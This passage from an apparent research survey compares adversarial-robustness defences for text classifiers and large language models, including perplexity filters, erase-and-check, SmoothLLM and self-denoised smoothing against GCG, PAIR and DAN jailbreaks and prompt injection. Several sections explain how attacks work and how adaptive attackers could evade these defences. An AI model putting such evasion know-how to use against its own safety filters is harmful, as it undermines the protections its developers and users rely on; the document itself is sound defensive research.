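The SST-2 result is also probably somewhat optimistic because Wang and colleagues apparently chose the scaling factor in the self-attention step on the test data. The figures for the chosen value, 1.5, are identical to the main test results. Accuracy under TextFooler was 30.4% at that value, compared with 17.5% at 0.5 and 18.7% at 2.5. With the least favourable value, PuRe would have scored slightly below ALS.

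Wang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. TextFooler queries the defended model but was not designed with PuRe in mind. They suggest that an informed attacker might look for substitutions that move the vectors at right angles to the direction PuRe removes. In the example, shifting "dull" from (0, 4) towards (1, 3) would do this. They expect such an attack to be much harder to construct, particularly with random estimates, but an attacker could reduce the randomness by averaging repeated queries.

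### Flooding and label smoothing

Flooding and label smoothing also avoid adversarial examples, but they act on the loss and the training labels. Flooding replaces the training loss $J$ with

$$\tilde J(\theta) = |J(\theta) - b| + b,$$

where $b$ is the flood level. With $b = 0.1$, a loss of 0.3 stays at 0.3, and training lowers it as usual. A loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16, so training now pushes $J$ back up towards 0.1. The model therefore never becomes extremely confident about its training texts.

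Flooding did badly as a defence in the PuRe experiments. Flooding-X, a version for language models, scored below ordinary BERT under TextFooler on four of the first six datasets, including SST-2, where its accuracy was 4.1%. Its inventors had reported better results, and Wang and colleagues suggest that different data or attacks may explain the difference. They also cite an independent study that found flooding ineffective on its own.

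Adversarial label smoothing (ALS) did better. It assigns the spare target probability in the way that gives the highest loss, instead of spreading it evenly over the labels. If a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and the first is correct, the spare probability goes to the third. ALS came closest to PuRe on SST-2 and MR, but on MRPC its accuracy under TextFooler was only 4.1%.

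Temperature scaling limits confidence too. Wang and Lin propose a version, TTSO++, that adjusts the temperature to the entropy $H(p)$ of the model's prediction:

$$T = T_{\text{base}} + \alpha H(p).$$

They describe it as lowering the temperature when the model is uncertain, but with their setting of $\alpha = 0.5$ the formula raises it. The effect is small, since with two labels and a base of 10 the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35.

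### Is regularisation a category?

Goyal and colleagues list InfoBERT under adversarial training as regularisation and call its two terms adversarial regularisers. This classification fits the version trained with FreeLB. The version with ordinary training uses the gradient only to rank words and never trains on a perturbed vector. In the PuRe paper, Wang and colleagues cite InfoBERT under both adversarial training and regularisation. They say in an appendix that InfoBERT aligns clean and adversarial samples, but neither of its terms compares the two.

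PuRe generates no adversarial examples, corrects no input and offers no proof of robustness, so it could only go under "miscellaneous" in Goyal and colleagues' scheme. The PuRe paper adds a fourth category for methods that add a term to the loss, but PuRe doesn't quite fit there either, because it adds no such term. PuRe changes the model's architecture, so it would fall under model and training-based approaches in Wang, Wang and Yang's survey.

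A separate category for regularisation would help developers find methods such as Flooding-X and ALS, which need no attack program or synonym list and take at most 1.1 times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and Lin favour such methods partly because they also suit tasks other than text classification.

Many methods in other categories also regularise. Miyato and colleagues presented adversarial training itself as a regulariser, ASCC penalises changes in the prediction, and certified training adds a worst-case bound to the loss. To keep these out, the new category has to exclude methods that use perturbed inputs or synonym lists, so its members have little in common beyond not using either. They work in different ways, and their results range from ALS's clear gains on film reviews to Flooding-X's losses.

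Regularisation therefore works better as an attribute of a defence, like "structure-free" in Li and colleagues' comparison, than as a category. InfoBERT would then have that attribute with or without FreeLB, but would count as adversarial training only with FreeLB.

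## Defences for large language models: filtering, rewriting and voting on prompts

A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt, so an attacker may want a forbidden answer instead of a wrong label. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as writing a phishing email, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Kumar and Mishra therefore count resistance to jailbreaks as part of a language model's robustness, along with accuracy.

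An altered film review has to keep its meaning, or its correct label may change, but a jailbreak can contain any text. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people don't check prompts, so an attacker gains little by hiding the changes. They suggest limiting how much computation the attacker can use instead of the size of the change. The attack they tested, GCG, used 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimate that it takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier.

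A language model can also defend itself correctly by refusing a harmful request, whereas a review classifier still has to label an altered review. The main drawback of a defence is therefore its effect on how the model answers harmless prompts.

### Four baseline defences from 2023

Jain and colleagues took three categories of defence from image recognition: detection, preprocessing and adversarial training. Detection and preprocessing roughly match the two halves of perturbation identification and correction. They tested the defences on models with about seven billion parameters against GCG, an attack that adds a string of mostly meaningless tokens to a harmful request.

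Their detector is a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of $n$ tokens it computes

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

and rejects the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. A second version applies the test to each stretch of ten tokens. Suppose a prompt has 30 ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, followed by ten meaningless ones with a probability of 0.0001 each. The average is 4.0 over the whole prompt and 9.2 over the last ten tokens, so with a threshold of 6 only the second version catches the attack.

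Both versions caught at least 99% of the attacked prompts on each of five models. They also flagged harmless instructions, on average 6% for the first version and 9% for the second. Jain and colleagues consider this too many to reject outright and suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence, much as ADFAR does with flagged reviews. The attacks they adapted to the filter were weaker, but the best still succeeded 52% of the time, and 32% of its prompts got past the second version.

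The two preprocessing defences change every prompt. In paraphrasing, a second language model, here GPT-3.5-turbo, rewords the prompt, which usually removes the meaningless string. Retokenisation keeps the wording but splits some tokens into smaller ones, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing". The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Model | No attack | GCG | GCG, paraphrased | GCG, retokenised |
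|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5 | 79 | 5 | 52 |
| Guanaco | 31 | 96 | 33 | 52 |
| Alpaca | 95 | 96 | 88 | – |
| Falcon | 78 | 70 | – | 78 |

With paraphrasing, Vicuna and Guanaco answer harmful requests about as often as they do without an attack. Paraphrasing helps little with Alpaca, which answers nearly every harmful request even without an attack. The small improvement for Alpaca occurs because GPT-3.5-turbo, which does the paraphrasing, sometimes returns a refusal instead of a paraphrase of the harmful request.

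Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions, by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5-turbo occasionally answered the instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Retokenisation lowered Vicuna's score on the same quality test by about seven points. It also raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna answered when there was no attack from 6% to 11%, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse only normally tokenised text.

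Adversarial training did worst, although it is the standard defence for image classifiers. Producing one GCG string can take hours, so training on fresh ones at every step was impractical. Jain and colleagues instead mixed human-written harmful requests, paired with refusals, into the training data. After this further training, Alpaca answered 89% of harmful requests without an attack, down from 95%, but still answered 95% of those with a GCG string. A stronger version, which also trained the model away from the harmful answers, left it repeating a single token in reply to almost any prompt.

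This is a weak test of adversarial training because the training data contained no GCG strings. But it shows why later work on prompts concentrated on defences that leave the model unchanged. Many companies also offer their models only as an online service, so a customer who wants extra protection can't retrain the models.

### Erase-and-check: a detector with a certificate

A perplexity filter may miss an attack that reads naturally. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a detector, erase-and-check, whose guarantee covers every possible added string up to a stated length. In its simplest form, the attacker may add tokens only at the end of a harmful request. The defender needs a safety filter $h$, which returns 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a safe one, and picks a maximum length $d$. The procedure is:

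1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again, then remove the last two, and so on up to $d$.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If $P_{-i}$ is the prompt without its last $i$ tokens, the decision is

$$\mathrm{EC}_d(P) = \max_{0 \leq i \leq d} h(P_{-i}).$$

Take the request "Write a convincing phishing email", with "lamp river seven" added, and count each word as one token. With $d = 5$ there are six checks. The added words may fool the filter on the full prompt, but the fourth check removes exactly those three words and leaves the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the procedure rejects the prompt whatever the three words were. The same reasoning applies to any added string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens:

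$$\mathrm{EC}_d(P + \alpha) \;\geq\; h(P) \qquad \text{whenever } |\alpha| \leq d.$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, the perturbation set contains about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens, yet 21 checks cover them all. Certified accuracy equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, so the defender can calculate it without any attacked prompts.

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, instructed to judge whether a request was harmful, flagged 92% of them. DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT that they trained on 400 of the requests, flagged all of the remaining 120. Even for requests similar to the training data, a perfect score on 120 is compatible with a true rate of about 97.5%. The filter could do much worse on requests of a different kind, which would weaken the certificate.

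### False alarms and running time

Increasing $d$ doesn't lower certified accuracy, but it causes more harmless prompts to be rejected, because each extra check can raise a false alarm. For example, removing the last two words from "Explain how to kill a Linux process" leaves "Explain how to kill a", which can look harmful. To reduce such errors, Kumar and colleagues told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear or incomplete, and trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts as well as full ones. With $d = 20$, the procedure wrongly rejected about 3% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and about 2% using DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, which include requests to explain supply and demand or describe the life of Marie Curie. Real users' questions about poisons or computer security would probably cause more false alarms.

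The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Kumar and colleagues also certify against one block inserted anywhere in the prompt, and against separate tokens scattered through it. For a 20-token prompt with $d = 5$, the counts are as follows:

| Added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 6 |
| One block anywhere | 91 |
| Scattered anywhere | 21,700 |

Checking a prompt for an inserted block of up to 20 tokens took 0.30 seconds with DistilBERT on one graphics card. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds with $d = 2$ but 28 seconds with $d = 6$, which is too slow for a chatbot. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters its tokens.

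Three faster variants lack the certificate. RandEC checks only a random 30% of the shortened versions. It caught over 90% of requests with up to 20 added tokens, in less than 0.03 seconds each. Its sample includes the version with no added tokens only about 30% of the time, so the filter must often have detected the request with some of those tokens still present. However, the attack targeted the filter's classification of the full prompt, so an attacker who planned for the shortened versions might do better. GreedyEC, which removes the token whose removal most raises the filter's "harmful" score and repeats this nine times, caught over 94%. GradEC, which uses gradients to choose the tokens to remove, caught 76%.

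The certificate assumes that the harmful request stays intact among the added tokens. It doesn't cover rewording of the request, which Kumar and colleagues leave to future work. They also see no reason why anyone would make a safe prompt look harmful, so the certificate doesn't cover that case either. That is reasonable when users write their own prompts. But if the model reads web pages or emails by other people, one of those people could add a harmful-looking sentence to get the text rejected, much as Rusert's attack does to detectors for classifiers.

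### Why one flag is better than a majority

Randomised smoothing would take a majority vote over the shortened versions. Kumar and colleagues show that this certifies much less. If the filter flags $s$ of the versions of the original request, a vote can cover at most

$$\min\big(s - 1,\; \lfloor d/2 \rfloor\big)$$

added tokens. With $d = 20$, that is never more than ten. It is often fewer, because shortening a harmful request soon removes the part that makes it harmful. If the filter flags only four versions, the limit is three tokens, whereas erase-and-check covers 20. A vote treats errors in both directions alike, which suits film reviews. Erase-and-check can let one flag decide because its certificate has to rule out only missed attacks.

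### SmoothLLM: a vote that depends on fragile attacks

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, vote on the model's responses instead. They had noticed that GCG strings are fragile. Randomly altering 10% of a string's characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM uses this as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
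2. Collect the model's response to each copy.
3. Have a judge, which may be another language model, decide whether each response is objectionable.
4. Return a randomly chosen response that agrees with the majority of these verdicts.

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a single altered copy does not lead to an objectionable response. For an odd number of copies, the defence succeeds with probability

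$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^{t} (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8, five copies raise the defence's chance of success to 94% and eleven raise it to 99%. If $\alpha$ is only 0.4, five copies lower it to 32%, so voting helps only when most altered copies defeat the attack. If most responses are objectionable, SmoothLLM returns one of them, even though the judge has flagged it. A developer with a reliable judge could have the system refuse instead.

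Robey and colleagues calculate $\alpha$ by assuming that an attack is $k$-unstable, meaning it fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the added string change. RanMASK's certificate requires only a limit on the number of words the attacker changes, whereas SmoothLLM's also depends on the attack being fragile, and an attacker can look for one that isn't.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing the attack a small probability $\varepsilon$ of surviving the changes. It uses data on known attacks to estimate how quickly their success falls off, which makes the guarantee more realistic for those attacks. Because the guarantee is fitted to observed attacks, it has much in common with an empirical defence, and the paper acknowledges that the estimates may not carry over to untested attacks. The paper covers only models with seven billion parameters.

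### Self-denoised smoothing: rewriting before the vote

Random changes also damage harmless text. RanMASK trains its classifier to cope with hidden words, but training a large language model this way takes a lot of compute, and customers without access to its parameters can't do it. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) notes that a model without this training makes mistakes on masked text, which lead to small certificates, and has the model repair the text before making a prediction. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) develops the method and also applies it to jailbreaks.

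For each copy, the defender hides random words, asks the model to fill the gaps, and then asks the same model to classify the completed text. From the altered sentence "I truly like this movie", one copy might be "I … like … movie", which the model could complete as "I really like that movie". The most frequent label wins. If $M(x,s)$ is the text with the words in the random selection $s$ hidden, $D$ the filling step and $f$ the classifier, the answer is

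$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P_s\big(f(D(M(x,s))) = c\big).$$

The filling step uses only the masked copy, so $D$ and $f$ together act as one classifier and RanMASK's counting argument still applies. When most of the words are hidden, filling the gaps would take too much guesswork, so Ji and colleagues delete the gaps instead.

They tested the method with Alpaca on 200 texts per dataset. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

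| Defence | SST-2, clean | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | AG News, clean | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 85.0 | 58.5 | 50.5 |
| SAFER | 85.0 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 83.0 | 55.5 | 53.0 |
| RanMASK | 84.0 | 52.5 | 48.0 | 82.0 | 58.0 | 53.0 |
| Self-denoised | 90.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 |

The gains on AG News are large enough to trust, but on SST-2 under TextBugger the lead over SAFER is only three texts. These tests hid only 5% of the words, far too few for a certificate, so they are evidence for an empirical defence.

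The certified tests hid more words and used 100 texts per dataset. When 5% of the words could be changed, certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News, apparently in relative terms. In a 20-word review, 5% is one word. The results for smaller percentages mean little on short reviews, because 4% of a review with fewer than 25 words is less than one word, so the certificate covers no change.

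### The same method against jailbreaks

Ji and colleagues also tried to stop Vicuna from answering 50 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model refused as harmful, with 15% and 30% of each prompt altered or hidden. The attack prompts in the first two rows were made for the undefended model, while in the last row the attacker could query the defended one.

| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM, 15% / 30% | RanMASK, 15% / 30% | Self-denoised, 15% / 30% |
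|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, reused | 0 | 74 / 24 | 88 / 86 | 100 / 100 |
| PAIR, reused | 0 | 72 / 54 | 60 / 78 | 72 / 86 |
| PAIR, adaptive | 28 | 56 / 50 | 56 / 66 | 58 / 68 |

SmoothLLM scored only 24% because in the other 76% of cases the model replied that it had trouble understanding the request. Ji and colleagues count these replies as failures because a model that can't understand its prompts is of no use to honest users. In terms of safety alone, the attack never succeeded. Self-denoising produced no such replies.

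Self-denoising failed on about a third of the requests against the adaptive attacker, who had only 20 queries per request. No certificate applies to these results, because the counting argument covers word replacements in classification. The method is also slow because, with ten copies, each prompt needs ten rounds of filling in and ten responses, as well as the judge's verdicts.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) rewrites the prompt in several ways that keep its meaning, then takes a vote over the model's responses. It trains a small network to choose the type of rewriting. The method is similar to Jain and colleagues' paraphrasing, which uses a single rewrite and no vote.

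### A router over three defences

Abouzaid and colleagues combine three defences for LLaMA 3, a model with eight billion parameters, on the theory that they make different mistakes:

- The entropy-based defence refuses a prompt if the model is too unsure of the first token of its answer. The limit depends on the dataset. Six equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.79, which is above the limit for FEVER (1.62) but below the one for HotpotQA (1.84).
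- The uncertainty-based defence trains the model to add "I am sure" to answers it already knew before this training and "I am unsure" to the rest. If "sure" has a probability of 0.3 and "unsure" 0.1, its certainty is 0.3/0.4, or 75%.
- The third defence is a version of PuRe, which removes the dominant direction from the token vectors and never refuses.

A small network, the router, takes 31 features as input, including the length of the text, the entropy and how much PuRe changed the vectors. It then picks one of the three defences to make the prediction. A second version averages the three defences' predictions instead, but picking one mostly worked better.

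The tests used fact-checking (FEVER), multi-step questions (HotpotQA) and common-sense questions (CSQA and SIQA). The attacks were typing errors, TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS. Abouzaid and colleagues calculate accuracy only for questions the system answers. The last column below is that accuracy multiplied by the share of questions answered, which makes it comparable with PuRe's. All figures are percentages.

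| Dataset | No defence | PuRe alone | Hybrid, answered questions | Hybrid, refused | Hybrid, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, clean | 51.8 | 81.7 | 95.1 | 14.1 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA, clean | 44.0 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 22.2 | 68.5 |
| CSQA, clean | 68.1 | 78.6 | 89.4 | 0.1 | 89.3 |
| SIQA, clean | 52.6 | 80.0 | 91.6 | 0.3 | 91.3 |
| FEVER, attacked | 24.5 | 76.3 | 89.4 | 81.1 | 16.9 |
| HotpotQA, attacked | 51.0 | 76.3 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 8.0 |
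| CSQA, attacked | 48.0 | 70.5 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 11.8 |
| SIQA, attacked | 40.6 | 75.5 | 94.1 | 96.8 | 3.0 |

On clean text, the hybrid clearly improves on PuRe for the two common-sense datasets. Under attack, it refuses so often that it answers only 3% to 17% of all questions correctly, while PuRe alone answers over 70% correctly. In effect, the hybrid is a good attack detector, refusing 0.3% of clean questions and 96.8% of attacked ones on SIQA. That suits a developer for whom a wrong answer is much worse than none, but PuRe is better for a user whose question contains a few typing errors.

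The reported attack success rates are harder to interpret. Abouzaid and colleagues define them as the share of attacked inputs that lead to wrong predictions, yet on CSQA the success rate and the refusal rate add up to 100.9%. They seem to have counted nearly every question the system answered as a successful attack.

Frequent refusal helps against jailbreaks and prompt injection (text that tries to override the developer's instructions). Abouzaid and colleagues compared the hybrid with two specialised detectors, ProtectAI v1 for prompt injection and NeMoGuard for jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of attacks refused.

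| Detector | SafeGuard (prompt injection) | AdvBench (harmful requests) | DAN (jailbreaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 40.8 | 0.6 | 73.7 |
| NeMoGuard | 21.3 | 85.6 | 96.4 |
| Hybrid with router | 90.4 | 97.3 | 85.7 |

NeMoGuard did better on DAN, a collection of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had used in practice. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute this to training on similar prompts. But they also say that NeMoGuard's training data included the DAN collection, with the same number of prompts, so it had probably been trained on the test prompts themselves.

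The hybrid also had the advantage of a different entropy limit for each of the three collections, but a real service would not know in advance which kind of attack to expect. The AdvBench and DAN columns do not measure false alarms, since a system that refused every prompt would score 100% on both.

Abouzaid and colleagues leave testing the whole system against adaptive attacks to future work. This testing is important because stronger adaptive attacks can get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes.

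### How the categories carry over

Most of the older categories still apply to prompts, but the methods in this section combine them more freely. None of these methods resembles perturbation direction control, and adversarial training has a smaller role because attacks take so much computation to generate.

| Method | Detects attacks | Changes the text the model reads | Votes | What the proof covers |
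|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Yes | No | No | No proof |
| Paraphrasing | No | Yes, by rewording | No | No proof |
| Erase-and-check | Yes | No | No | Up to $d$ tokens added to a request that the filter recognises |
| SmoothLLM | Judges responses | Yes, by random characters | Yes | Attacks that are $k$-unstable |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Judges responses, for jailbreaks only | Yes, by hiding and refilling words | Yes | Replaced words in classification |
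| Hybrid with router | Yes | No | No | No proof |

Erase-and-check belongs to both perturbation identification and certification, a combination that Goyal and colleagues don't anticipate when they argue for a separate certification category. They object that methods which identify perturbations must have seen similar ones before, but erase-and-check only has to recognise the original request, not the string added to it. Self-denoised smoothing likewise combines correction with certification. Its proof holds even if the filling step doesn't restore the original words, but better filling gives the correct label more votes and so certifies more texts.

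## The same defences compared: one benchmark and five criteria

If a defence's category predicted how well it works, defences in the same category would perform alike. Published figures can't show whether they do, because researchers chose their own attacks, synonym lists and query limits. In 2021, Li and colleagues tested eleven defences under the same rules, using each to protect a BERT classifier on AG News texts and IMDB film reviews.

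### The rules of the benchmark

Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on all test texts and accuracy under attack on 1,000 randomly chosen ones. The attackers were TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, with these limits:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as judged by a sentence encoder.
- The attacker may try at most 50 substitutes per word.
- It may change at most 30% of the words in a news text and 10% in a film review.
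- It may query the model at most 50 times for each word in the text.

News texts average 44 words and reviews 208, so an attacker may change about 13 words in a typical news text and 20 in a typical review. The query limit is 2,200 for such a news text and 10,400 for such a review. Without limits like these, some attacks change every word in a sentence. Li and colleagues set the limits on substitutes and changed words by relaxing them until the accuracy of an undefended BERT stopped falling much. They left out slower searches such as Genetic, which did poorly within the query limit.

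No defence could use the attacker's synonym lists, which came from counter-fitted embeddings. The defender's lists came from ordinary GloVe embeddings, but the two sets still overlap. About 70% of the words in the defender's lists also appear in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words, the attacker's lists contain 73% of the defender's synonyms.

The table gives percentage accuracy on clean text and under two attacks, TextFooler (TF) and BERT-Attack (BA). MixADA is augmentation that also trains on blends of examples, and PGD-K is standard PGD training.

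| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TF | AG News, BA | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TF | IMDB, BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| PGD-K | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
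| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

An accuracy near 30% measured on 1,000 texts is uncertain by about three points in either direction. The accuracies of FreeLB, TAVAT, InfoBERT and SAFER on AG News under TextFooler are therefore too close to rank, although SAFER is a certified defence and the other three are forms of adversarial training.

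Data augmentation ranks second on AG News under TextFooler but is among the weakest defences on IMDB, because a few attacked copies cover less of what an attacker can do to a long review. Even with separate synonym lists, augmentation has an advantage because, as Li and colleagues note, the defender has to know the attack program to generate the training texts.

### Two certified defences that change places

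SAFER and RanMASK are both randomised smoothing methods, but which one performs better depends on the dataset. Under TextFooler, RanMASK leads SAFER by 6 points on AG News and trails it by 17.5 on IMDB.

The likely reason is the share of words that RanMASK hides. The AG News figure is for a version that hides 90%. Zeng and colleagues, who developed RanMASK, hid only 30% on IMDB, and Li and colleagues took their settings from the original papers. RanMASK's clean accuracy on IMDB is as high as undefended BERT's, which also suggests light masking. With 5% of the words hidden on AG News, RanMASK kept 21.5% accuracy under TextFooler, ten points below SAFER, so changing the share of hidden words can reverse the order of the two methods on the same dataset.

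The benchmark also measures how many queries an attacker needs, on the assumption that a model is more robust if it takes longer to break. Query counts and accuracy can rank defences differently. On IMDB, TextFooler needed an average of 1,493 queries per text against RanMASK and 606 against TAVAT, but RanMASK ended up with the lower accuracy.

### FreeLB++: the same search in a larger region

Li and colleagues developed FreeLB++ themselves. FreeLB++ leaves out the projection that keeps FreeLB's shifts of the embeddings inside a small ball, and it takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. If each step has length $\alpha$ and the search starts near zero, the length of the shift after $t$ steps is still limited:

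$$\|\delta_t\| \leq t\alpha .$$

For example, 30 steps of 0.03 can reach a distance of at most 0.9, whereas FreeLB with a radius of 0.1 would stay within 0.1 however many steps it took.

Li and colleagues varied the radius for FreeLB and for PGD-K. The table shows percentage accuracy on AG News.

| Radius | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack | PGD-K, clean | PGD-K, TextFooler | PGD-K, BERT-Attack |
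|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| 1 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| No limit | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |

The last two rows are identical because a radius of 1 was too large to restrict the search. Li and colleagues suggest that a small region contains only weak adversarial examples, so training on them does not prepare the model for a strong attack. Searching too far also does harm, because the shifted embeddings no longer resemble the original text. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD-K without a limit. Thirty steps require thirty forward and backward passes for each batch, whereas ordinary training needs one.

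A larger radius helps PGD-K even more than it helps FreeLB, so the radius probably accounts for much of FreeLB++'s lead. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to raise clean accuracy, for which a small radius is enough. TAVAT and InfoBERT also use a norm ball, and the benchmark kept their original settings, so a larger ball might have improved them too.

FreeLB++'s lead also depends on the attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, it scores 41.8%, less than plain FreeLB and almost eight points less than RanMASK. On IMDB, Li and colleagues report a large margin under all attackers, but under BERT-Attack FreeLB++ is only 1.4 points ahead of SAFER, or 14 texts in 1,000. Their conclusion that adversarial training remains the most effective defence holds for FreeLB++ under TextFooler and TextBugger, but not for every method they call adversarial training.

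### Counting votes and averaging scores

SAFER, RanMASK and DNE classify many random copies of each text. The main results average the model's scores over these copies, 100 per text on AG News and 16 on IMDB. Li and colleagues also tried counting one vote per copy, which made SAFER and RanMASK look much stronger. These figures are for AG News under TextFooler:

| Defence | Average of scores (%) | Vote (%) |
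|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9 | 47.9 |

Li and colleagues attribute this improvement largely to TextFooler's search method. The attack tries substitutes for a word and keeps the one that most lowers the correct label's score. Suppose a substitute lowers the average score from 0.98 to 0.95 but all 100 copies still get the correct label. Averaging reveals that drop, so the attack can build on the substitution, but a vote stays at 100 out of 100, so the attack moves on from the word.

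This also explains why the gain is smallest when RanMASK hides 90% of the words. The masked copies then differ a lot and their votes are split more often, so a substitute word is more likely to change the vote count. Hiding 5% gives a gain of 47 points, but masking so few words can't certify robustness to even one substitution.

An attacker who used only the final label might do better against voting, but Li and colleagues knew of no effective attack on it. They recommend averaging for comparing defences. The certificates of SAFER and RanMASK apply to voting, so the main results, which use averaging, cover uncertified versions of both methods.

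### Sharing the attacker's synonyms

Li and colleagues repeated the AG News test after giving three defences the attacker's synonym lists. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Each defence lost 0.5 to 0.9 points on clean text.

With shared lists, all three methods would rank ahead of RanMASK and data augmentation, which they trail when the lists are separate. A paper that gives its own method the attacker's list and compares it with FreeLB, which uses no list, therefore measures the combined effect of the method and the list. Even the separate lists used here may somewhat favour the defender, because they overlap so much.

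The results include no detector, no spelling corrector and no model trained with interval bound propagation, although Li and colleagues list that last approach in their overview. Plain interval bounds become too wide to be useful in a model as deep as BERT. A detector would need a different measure, because accuracy under attack doesn't specify how to count an altered text that the detector flags and leaves unlabelled.

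### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

To test PuRe, Wang and colleagues set up the competing defences with the 2021 benchmark's software. They attacked every text in the test sets, using each attack's default settings. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler for the six defences that also appear in the 2021 results under the same or nearly the same name.

| Defence | SST-2 | SUBJ | CR | MR | MRPC | SICK |
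|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 25.3 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 20.8 |
| PGD | 12.6 | 46.9 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 37.2 |
| FreeLB | 10.8 | 44.4 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 11.5 | 28.1 |
| TAVAT | 12.2 | 50.3 | 15.2 | 11.8 | 8.7 | 35.5 |
| InfoBERT | 8.3 | 35.7 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 27.0 |
| DNE | 10.9 | 48.5 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 22.0 | 29.5 |
| SAFER | 7.6 | 32.9 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 3.1 | 27.8 |

SAFER was second only to FreeLB++ on IMDB in 2021, but here it comes last of the six defences on four datasets. PGD beats FreeLB on five of the six datasets, whereas FreeLB was ahead on both datasets in 2021. The six datasets are mostly single sentences or sentence pairs, and the attacker had no added limit on the share of words it could change. Either of these may explain why the rankings differ. The comparison leaves out FreeLB++ and RanMASK, so it doesn't test their 2021 results.

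Wang and colleagues also tested how much data augmentation improves robustness on SST-2 by adding one to four attacked copies of each training text. Robustness improved at first, then levelled off below PuRe's at about three or four copies.

Some newer figures may not be comparable with the 2021 benchmark. Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler for their method on IMDB. Their figures for undefended BERT, MixADA and ASCC match those of Li and colleagues to the decimal, both on clean text and under attack, so they probably copied these results. If so, their own method and its competitors may have been tested with different limits on TextFooler.

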